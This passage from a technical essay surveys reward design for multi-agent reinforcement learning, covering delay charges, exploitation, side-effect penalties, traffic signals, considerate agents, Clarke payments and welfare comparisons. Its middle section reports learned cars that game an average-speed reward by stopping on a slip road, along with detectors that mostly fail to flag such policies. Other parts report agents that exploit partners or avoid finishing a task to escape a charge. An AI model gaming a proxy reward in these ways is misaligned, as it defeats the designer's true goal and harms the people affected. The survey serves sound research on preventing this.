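Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a way to measure the problem:

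exploitation = the larger of 0 and (reward when learning independently − reward when cooperating)

In the corridor, A loses 16 steps if only A pays a charge and 12 if neither A nor B does, so A's exploitation is 4 steps.

Chelărescu tested agents that learn to pay each other in the Escape Room game, where one agent has to lose a point pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door. He cut the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, which made the test hard because only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would leave both agents better off. Independent learners stayed where they were and got 0. Agents that could make payments cooperated at first, but then the one at the door stopped paying and the other kept pulling the lever at a loss. When agents could refuse payments, both the exploitation and the cooperation stopped.

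The agent that pays can also be the one harmed. In Chelărescu's river-cleaning test, the cleaner ended with 100 points and the apple picker that paid it ended with −60, whereas independent learners got 5 each. The group's total rose from 10 to 40, so a designer who looked only at the total would have called the scheme a success.

### Interfering with others and avoiding the finish

An extra term in the reward can give an agent a reason to meddle. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) studied agents that received a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person who would eat it. No future task could involve the sushi once it was eaten, so the agent took a longer route to its goal to push the dish off the belt.

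The remedy was to add a baseline in which the agent does nothing, and to limit the bonus to tasks that would still have been achievable in that baseline. This cut interferences per episode from 1 to 0 in the exact version of the method, and from 0.64 to 0.05 in a version that estimated the bonus with a neural network.

Krakovna and colleagues also define an incentive to interfere in a way that can be used as a test. An agent has this incentive if, when the reward for its own task is set to zero and only the extra term is left, some behaviour scores better than the baseline.

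The test can reveal whose delay a charge leaves out. Suppose B needs 20 steps if A does nothing, and 15 if A holds robot D back for 10 steps. If the charge covers only B's delay and can fall below zero, A gains 5 by obstructing D. The courteous car of Sun and colleagues did much the same when it backed up to block the vehicle behind it. Preventing the charge from falling below zero removes this incentive, but it also removes any reason to help B in harmless ways. If the designer can measure D's delay, it is better to include it in the charge, because obstructing D then adds 10 and subtracts only 5.

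How often the designer resets the baseline also matters. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline resets at every step, the agent is charged for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a robot that puts a pallet down in a corridor might be charged once for the expected delay and then have no reason to pick the pallet up again. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, but for delay this makes the comparison noisier.

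An agent can also avoid a charge by preventing the event that triggers it. Suppose the simulator records B's delay only when B arrives. A is charged 12 for blocking B for 12 steps, but nothing for blocking B until the episode ends, because B never arrives. The designer can prevent this by charging for each step of delay as it happens, or by counting the delay on every unfinished trip up to the time limit.

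Agents sometimes put off finishing their own task. Kong and colleagues tested a version of the Stag Hunt in which an agent leaves the game after one successful hunt. A hare is worth 1 point. A stag is worth 10, but catching it takes at least two agents, which share the points. Agents trained on the group's reward did worse than LASE agents, and Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule about leaving. An agent that hunts early receives no reward from the others' later hunts, so it may wait until the last few steps and then miss its chance to catch a stag. Crediting agents with the group's reward after they have left should remove the reason to wait.

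Too high a weight can stop an agent from starting a task. If a delivery is worth 20 steps and delays others by 12, the robot should make it. At a weight of 2, the charge is 24, so the robot stays at its station. The delay it causes falls to zero, which looks like a success unless someone also counts the deliveries.

### Moving the delay out of sight

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained autonomous cars to join a motorway from a slip road among simulated human drivers. The goal was to keep everyone's average journey short, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room, but the average journey became much longer.

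For example, suppose cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, and one more car merging slows everyone, including itself, to 27. With 20 cars on the motorway, the average speed is 27 if the car merges, but (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6, if it stops instead. The stopped car counts as a single zero in the average however long it stands there, while its journey time keeps growing. With fewer than 9 cars on the motorway, merging would give the higher average, so a test in light traffic would miss the problem.

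Pan and colleagues tried four faulty rewards on their road networks, and three led to worse results on the true goal. One measured speed only near the merge, which they compare to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A delay charge has the same weakness if its sensors cover only part of the warehouse.

As the networks grew, the cars switched from merging to blocking with little warning, so a charge that works with a small network may fail with a larger one.

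Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. Their score is the chance that a detector rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. For the policies trained on average speed, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The detector that scored 71% scored only 57% on the policies trained on speed near the merge. Measuring journey times directly would be far more reliable.

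Later researchers have used the same motorway to test remedies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that average speed is a sensible measure as long as cars drive roughly as people do, since higher speeds then go with shorter journeys. The link breaks when cars do something people hardly ever do, such as stopping on a slip road indefinitely. They therefore penalise a policy for getting into situations that are rare under a human-like policy:

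objective = proxy reward − λ × √(divergence from the human-like policy)

The proxy reward here is average speed. In the theory, λ is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under human-like driving. No penalty is needed if the correlation is perfect.

| Policy | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
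| Trained on average speed, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The penalty turned a result 25 times worse than human-like driving into one about twice as good. But Laidlaw and colleagues report the result for the best of several values of λ, and choosing that value requires knowing the true reward. A designer who can record everyone's journey time in a simulator should train on those times instead.

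Other methods make more sense where nobody can write down the true goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting the faulty reward with feedback about which behaviour people prefer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training for the worst case among the true rewards the proxy might stand for.

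The designer can also add the missing place to the reward. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a traffic light that lets cars onto a motorway from a slip road. Its reward counts motorway speeds but subtracts the slip-road queue as a fraction of the slip road's capacity. A half-full slip road subtracts 0.5, which the light can offset by raising speed at the merge by a third of the free-flow speed. A much larger penalty starts when the slip road is 90% full and grows as it fills further. The paper notes that this discourages queues from spilling back but cannot guarantee that they won't. A queue that does spill back may delay drivers on local streets who aren't joining the motorway, and the reward doesn't include their time.

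### A test procedure

A designer can check for all of these distortions with a few extra runs, starting by training at several weights on the charge, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, with several runs at each. Comparison with the runs at 0 shows what the charge changes, and the runs at 3 exaggerate any tendency to stand aside needlessly. Pan and colleagues saw behaviour change abruptly with network size, so the tests are worth repeating whenever the network grows.

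For each weight, the designer should report the agents' own time, everyone else's time, and the total, all without the charge. Suppose that at a weight of 0.1 agents take 30 steps and delay others by 20, and at a weight of 1 they take 33 steps and delay others by 12. The reward, which includes the charge, falls from −32 to −45, even though the total time lost drops from 50 steps to 45.

These figures should also be available for each agent. In a coin-collecting test in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, one agent trailed behind the other for the whole run and never picked up a coin. The group still collected every coin, so the problem was visible only in the individual counts.

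Comparing the reward with the measured times also helps to tell a distortion from a failure to learn. On Pan and colleagues' motorway, the reward went up while journeys got longer, so the reward was wrong. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), by contrast, traffic lights trained to reduce waiting time ended up with 320 seconds of waiting, against 4.4 seconds for lights rewarded for the *change* in waiting time. The first reward measured the right thing, so its poor result suggests that the lights failed to learn from it, in which case changing the weight would be the wrong response.

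Next, the designer can test agents with unfamiliar partners. Combining agents from separate training runs will expose hawks that collide and doves that both wait. Some partners should be uncharged agents, to measure exploitation with Chelărescu's formula. Others can be scripted, such as one that always goes and one that always waits, because a sensible agent should behave differently with each. The specialists that McKee and colleagues observed did the same work whichever agents they were grouped with.

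Finally, the designer should look for delay outside the measured area by recording queues at the entrances, robots still waiting to start, and trips unfinished at the time limit. If 80 of 100 trips finish in 10 minutes each and the other 20 are still stuck after 30, the average for finished trips is 10 minutes, but the average for all 100 is at least 14. The number of trips requested should equal the total finished, under way and waiting to start. Any shortfall means that some trips are missing from the records. If delay outside the area rises with the weight while delay inside it falls, the agents are probably moving the delay rather than removing it.

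## Whether the charge reflects the welfare of those delayed

A designer can measure delay accurately, give it a weight of 1 and train agents that respond sensibly, and people can still end up worse off. The charge is in minutes, while welfare means how well people actually fare. Reducing the charged delay improves welfare if four assumptions hold:

1. The charge covers everyone the agent affects.
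2. A minute costs each of them the same.
3. One person's gain can make up for another's loss.
4. Time is what matters to them.

A charge based on total delay can fail to reflect welfare in ordinary cases. A traffic light whose sensors count vehicles treats a bus with 40 passengers the same as a car with one person in it. Counting people instead would give an ambulance with three people on board less weight than a coach party on a day trip. A plan that saves nine drivers 2 minutes each by making a tenth wait 15 lowers the total delay by 3 minutes, but the nine can't transfer the time they save to the tenth. A robot that would only have queued at the packing station loses nothing by arriving later.

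### Counting people instead of vehicles

Suppose a traffic light must hold either a bus carrying 40 people or ten cars carrying one person each for 30 seconds. A light that minimizes total delay to vehicles will hold the bus, because that adds 30 seconds of delay rather than 300. But holding the bus delays people by 1,200 seconds in total, compared with 300 for the cars, so a light that minimizes total delay to people will hold the cars instead.

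Most research on learning traffic lights counts vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on multi-agent learning for traffic lights, and found only 2 whose rewards considered other ways of travelling, such as walking. Their own controller uses this reward:

reward = −(people in delayed vehicles + pedestrians waiting to cross)

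A vehicle counts as delayed when it moves at less than 5 km/h. The researchers simulated three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, in seven traffic scenarios with 20 runs each. These are the average delays in the rush hour, in seconds:

| | Per person | Per vehicle | Per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 160 | 311 | 304 |
| CMRM, a rival learning method | 143 | 238 | 57 |
| The new controller | 101 | 134 | 72 |

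The best rival in this scenario, excluding a variant of the new controller, averaged 114 seconds per person. Across the scenarios, the new controller beat the best rival's total by at least 10.2%, except when traffic was close to the road's capacity. The gain was then only 2.75%, because better timing can't increase that capacity.

These results show that the controller works well, but not how much of the gain comes from counting people. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues would have had to train the same controller to count vehicles instead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a modified max-pressure rule that gives a better idea of the effect of counting people. Standard max-pressure control gives a green light to the traffic with the greatest imbalance between the queue before the junction and the queue after it. The modified rule multiplies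 each queue's weight by the average number of people per vehicle. In simulations, this significantly reduced bus travel times and shortened the average passenger's trip in most scenarios, while delaying private cars only slightly more.

Counting everyone equally can still work against a small group. Zhang and colleagues' controller makes a separate choice for each junction and one shared choice of the next two phases' combined length. In off-peak traffic, this design cut the average vehicle's delay from 130 seconds to 98, but raised the average pedestrian's wait from 51 to 77. The researchers think this is probably because far more people were in vehicles than on foot.

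Passengers on different kinds of public transport can also fare differently. Zhang, Nassir and Haghani (2026), in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*, simulated six junctions along a tram line, again counting each traveller equally. In the rush hour, trams waited 91 seconds with their method, compared with 127 with fixed timing. Buses waited 352 seconds, about the same as with fixed timing but much longer than the 239 seconds under CMRM. In all five scenarios, buses did worse than under CMRM, although fewer passengers were delayed. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences mean little.

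This reward's measure of delay is also questionable, because it counts only people in vehicles moving at less than 0.02 km/h, which is practically standing still. A full bus crawling at 2 km/h therefore adds nothing to the penalty. The paper does describe this count as a proxy for passengers' accumulated delay.

An operator can choose how much weight to give buses instead of counting passengers. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) trains a controller with a bus weight between 0 and 1 that the operator can change while the system is running. An extra penalty for the longest delays to other vehicles discourages the controller from making a few drivers wait a long time. But the paper measures delay only within 250 metres of the junction, so the charge leaves out anyone stuck further back.

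### When a minute costs some people more

Suppose a traffic light must delay either an ambulance carrying three people, one of them a patient, for 20 seconds, or 30 people on leisure trips for 10 seconds each. If everyone's time counts equally, the ambulance should wait, because that causes 60 person-seconds of delay rather than 300. But if each second of delay harms the patient 100 times as much as it harms anyone else, the ambulance's delay counts as 2,040 person-seconds, and the leisure traffic should wait.

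Zhang and colleagues leave emergency vehicles to future work in their Elgin Street study, but suggest giving them priority while limiting the effect on other traffic. A fixed rule is probably better than a weight, because everyone agrees who should go first and nobody has to assign a value to the patient's time.

The harm done by a minute of delay can also vary for the same person. A passenger delayed 5 minutes on the way to a station may lose no time if they had 10 minutes to spare, but may miss the train and lose an hour if they had only 4. A squared or threshold cost doesn't capture this unless its threshold happens to match the timetable.

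### Giving the agent a share of others' rewards

A more general approach puts others' own goals into the agent's reward instead of their time. This is the idea of *Be Considerate*, the source of the example with the factory key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the acting agent doesn't know exactly what others want, but has a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each. When everyone acts at the same time, its reward is:

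reward = α₁ × own reward + sum over every other agent i of αᵢ × expected reward of agent i

The multipliers are "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1, αᵢ is the weight on agent i's interests.

Suppose an agent takes a tool from a shed, finishes with it early and carries it around for the rest of its shift. Any other agent that needs it has to wait. If returning the tool early takes 6 extra steps and spares another agent a 40-step wait, the agent returns it whenever the weight on the other agent's delay is above 0.15. A reward that depended only on whether the tool was back at the end of the shift would not penalize this delay.

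In the experiment with the key, any weight above 1/90 made the first agent return it. At weights above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first. This lowered the first agent's score by 8 points and raised the second's by 8, so the group's total did not change.

Most of the paper's formulas are for an agent that finishes before the others begin, like a cook in a shared kitchen. Write V(s) for the total reward another agent can expect if the first one leaves the world in state s, and P(V) for the probability that V is the right function. On finishing, the acting agent receives:

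final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F

Here γ is the discount factor, and F has three versions:

- **Expected case:** the sum of P(V) × V(s).
- **Worst case:** the smallest V(s) among the functions with a probability above zero.
- **Harm but not help:** the sum of P(V) × the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the state at the start.

A fourth version protects whichever known agent fares worst. It replaces α₂ × F with the smallest value of αᵢ × (expected V of agent i) among the agents. This differs from the worst case, which protects against a wrong guess about what someone wants.

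Suppose a robot can leave a trolley in one of three places, and B, C and D are equally likely to need it next. The table shows how many steps each would take to fetch it, so lower is better.

| Trolley left | B | C | D | Expected case | Worst case | Harm but not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 13 | 13 | 4 | **10** | 13 | **10** |
| Near B and C | 2 | 2 | 17 | **7** | 17 | 14.3 |
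| In the middle | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | **9** | 11.7 |

If we ignore the robot's own effort, the robot puts the trolley near B and C in the expected-case version and in the middle in the worst-case version. In the harm-only version, it leaves the trolley where it was, because moving it would hurt D, and the gains to B and C don't count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern with a doll that six agents wanted to play with. The harm-only version still lets the robot harm D in one way if it compensates D in another.

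### The kitchen and the garden

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added kitchen tests to the 2022 version of their paper. They compared an agent that ignored others, one that considered only what it might itself want to do next, and one that considered the next cook. The table shows the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook. "Fails" means that the next cook couldn't finish.

| | Ignores others | Considers its own next task | Considers the next cook |
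|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 0, fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up after peanuts | 0, fails | 1, fails | 2, 0 |
| Put the salt back | 0, fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The next cook was allergic to peanuts, so the kitchen needed disinfecting, not just an ordinary clean. The agent that considered only itself also put the salt on a high shelf, which suited a tall agent but not the shorter one that came next. It is easy to misjudge other people's burdens by assuming they match one's own, and charging the same amount for a minute of anyone's delay is a version of this mistake.

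In another test, three agents had to reach an exit, losing 1 point per step, and the shortest path crossed agent 2's garden. Agent 2 lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. A charge for delay alone would have sent everyone through the garden. When the acting agent gave agent 2's reward a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced agent 3 to take the longer path. The fence saved agent 2 at most 20 points, so the group lost at least 30 overall.

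The researchers also tried protecting what others are able to do, rather than their expected reward. The acting agent had to leave a mail-room key somewhere, and five other agents could each enter only some of the rooms. At a weight of 1, it left the key where two of them could reach it. At 5, it chose a place that four could reach, and at 25 it walked to a distant spot that all five could reach. This reward can be calculated without estimating how much each agent values its mail, but it treats all five as equally in need of it.

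### Will the agent still finish?

Others' interests enter the sequential reward only when the acting agent finishes, so it might avoid them by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy for the expected-case reward does finish, with probability 1, if:

- the agent doesn't discount later rewards (γ = 1)
- its own reward is negative at every step
- some policy is certain to finish from any state.

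The proof is that an agent that might go on forever would keep losing points, so its expected total would be minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite total, however badly the others do afterwards, so it is better.

This result can fail when future losses are discounted. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent loses 1 point per step, and it could finish in one step. If it never finishes, it loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. If two other agents come next and each needs 30 steps, their discounted losses are about 9.6 points each. With a weight of 1 on their losses, the agent loses 1 + 0.9 × 19.2, or about 18 points, by finishing, so it never finishes. The agent has harmed nobody, but its penalty includes the losses from the others' ordinary work. Subtracting what they would have lost anyway removes that part of the penalty.

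The approach also depends on the list of possible rewards. The 2022 paper warns that if the list is wrong, the agent may fail to accommodate others or may even harm them. It also assumes that the others follow fixed policies and don't learn to take advantage of a considerate agent.

### Asking agents what delay costs them

A designer who doesn't know how much a delay harms other agents could ask them, but they may exaggerate. In the corridor, suppose A would lose 4 steps by moving aside and B would lose only 3 by taking a detour. If the charge depends on what B reports, B can report a loss of 12 and A will move. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training favours whatever report gets B through sooner.

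The Clarke payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke, removes this incentive. Each agent reports its losses under every plan, and the designer chooses the plan with the lowest reported total. Each agent then pays for the loss its report causes the others:

payment of agent i = others' reported loss under the chosen plan − the lowest loss they could have had if i's report were ignored

Suppose a warehouse has to close one of two aisles for repairs, with these true losses:

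| | North aisle closed | South aisle closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

If everyone is truthful, the south aisle closes. Without A's report, the north aisle would have closed and B and C would have lost nothing, so A pays 7. Ignoring either B's or C's report wouldn't change the decision, so B and C pay nothing.

If B reports a loss of 8 instead of 4, the total for closing the south aisle becomes 11, so the north aisle closes and B avoids its loss of 4. But B's report has raised the others' loss from 3 to 10, so B pays 7 and is worse off by 3. A can't gain by lying either. If A reports 100, it still pays 7, because its payment depends only on the others' reports. If A reports 6, the north aisle closes and it loses 10 instead of paying 7.

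This works in general because an agent's loss plus its payment equals the group's total loss, with the others' losses taken from their reports, minus a term the agent can't influence. The designer minimises the reported total, so an agent that reports truthfully gets the designer to minimise exactly what the agent wants to minimise. The difference reward has the same structure.

For the charge to work, agents must know their own losses and be able to express them in the unit of the charge. If that unit is money, a rich driver may report a larger loss than a poor one for the same inconvenience. The designer must also find the plan with the lowest total loss, which is hard with many robots and routes.

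The money can't simply go to those who lost out. If A's payment went to B and C according to their reported losses, B could report a loss of 6 instead of 4. The south aisle would still close, and B would receive 6.

The charge can also fail to reflect the loss to delayed agents if others collude. If B and C agree to report 20 each, the north aisle closes. It would still close if only one of their reports were ignored, so neither pays anything, and A loses 10.

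A company that owns all the robots can avoid these problems by reading each robot's deadline from its own records. The Clarke payment is more useful when the agents belong to different owners and only those owners know what a delay costs them.

### Can one person's loss be compared with another's?

Even truthful reports may use different scales. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling an agent's reward function leaves its own best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total for the group. Suppose plan X reduces B's reward by 3 points and plan Y reduces A's by 4, so X has the smaller total loss. If B's rewards are doubled, the loss from X rises to 6 and Y has the smaller loss. B would behave exactly as before, so observing B can't reveal which scale is right.

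An alternative is to use voting methods, which need only each agent's order of preference. In one such method, each agent scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that the agent likes less. No agent can gain influence by inflating its numbers. But preference orders leave out how much is at stake, so two leisure drivers would outvote an ambulance on who goes first.

Putting people's priorities on a common scale also involves a choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each person's list of weights to the same geometric length before averaging, and notes that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose one person cares only about waiting time, and another cares equally about waiting time and safety. In the average, waiting time counts 3 times as much as safety if each person's weights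 add up to 1, but about 2.4 times as much if the lists have the same geometric length.

Even when losses are measured on a common scale, people can disagree about how to combine them. Suppose plan X delays three people by 0, 0 and 12 minutes, and plan Y delays each of them by 5. X has the lower total, 12 against 15, but Y is better for the worst-off person. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise that gives more weight to agents with lower expected rewards. If, for example, the longest delay counts double, X scores 24 and Y scores 20, so Y is better. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats learning what people want as a statistical task and combining their interests as a normative one, and more data about drivers won't settle whether to choose X or Y.

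Frustration is harder to compare than time. Two people who both rate their frustration at 7 out of 10 may feel quite different levels of it, and as Alamdari and colleagues note in *Policy Aggregation*, economists and philosophers have long doubted that such comparisons have a universal scale. But people often make rough comparisons, for example when they give up a seat to someone who looks exhausted. Setting a traffic light also requires some comparison, because almost any timing makes somebody wait longer, and even counting everyone's minute equally is a way of comparing them.

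A sensible compromise is to use the same frustration curve for everyone, with exceptions for differences that others can check, such as a medical emergency. If the curve varied with each person's impatience, impatient people would get through faster.

### Is a simulated agent's frustration anyone's welfare?

In most of the systems here, an agent's frustration is a number that the designer subtracts from its reward. Since rescaling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change its best policy, the size of that number can't measure how much anything matters to the agent. The designer could also delete the frustration term, and it would be odd to say that doing so relieved anyone's suffering. On this view, a robot's delay matters only through its effects on people, such as a late delivery.

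A simulated agent can also represent a real person. If a simulated pedestrian's frustration curve comes from a survey of real pedestrians, the resulting frustration score is evidence about their welfare, though only as good as the survey. Reducing that score in the simulation is then worthwhile because it may help people at a real crossing.

Some philosophers hold that a state counts as a feeling because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If they are right, an artificial agent could in principle be frustrated in a sense that matters morally. Others think that feelings require a living body, or at least something that present machines lack. Even on the first view, a penalty in a reward function isn't enough for frustration. A simple program that learns to avoid a penalty may have no state that works like frustration in a person, and an agent that did have feelings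 might not feel them in proportion to its reward. The penalties in a small grid world are therefore very weak evidence of frustration, and a designer who takes the possibility seriously would need evidence other than the reward.

### Fairness to the agents that pay the charge

The charged agents may carry people too. In Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues charged only some of the self-driving cars for the delay they imposed, at a weight of 0.1. Compared with the human drivers they replaced, the cars' travel times changed as follows:

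| Cars charged | Charged cars | Uncharged cars | All self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.74% faster | 3.74% faster |
| Most influential 10% | 0.18% slower | 4.21% faster | 3.78% faster |
| Random 10% | 3.45% faster | 3.78% faster | 3.75% faster |
| All | 3.79% faster | – | 3.79% faster |

When the most influential tenth were charged, they lost slightly while the other self-driving cars gained over 4%. The charge may not have caused this apparent unfairness, since the influential cars may have had worse routes to begin with. The average for all self-driving cars hardly changed, so the figures would fit even if the charge had not harmed the charged cars. To find out, the researchers would have to report how the same cars did without a charge. When the charged cars were chosen at random, the gap was only 0.33 percentage points, about half the standard deviation between runs.

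If the charge does cause the gap, it burdens people for reasons they can hardly control. Each car's start, destination and departure time were fixed, so a car was influential largely because of where and when its passengers had to travel. A weight of 1 or less keeps a car from giving up more time than it estimates others will gain, but it doesn't prevent the same car from giving way every day.

Charging every car spreads the burden more widely, but takes many more simulations. An operator could instead compensate the passengers who regularly lose time, but would have to fund the payments from a real toll or its own money.
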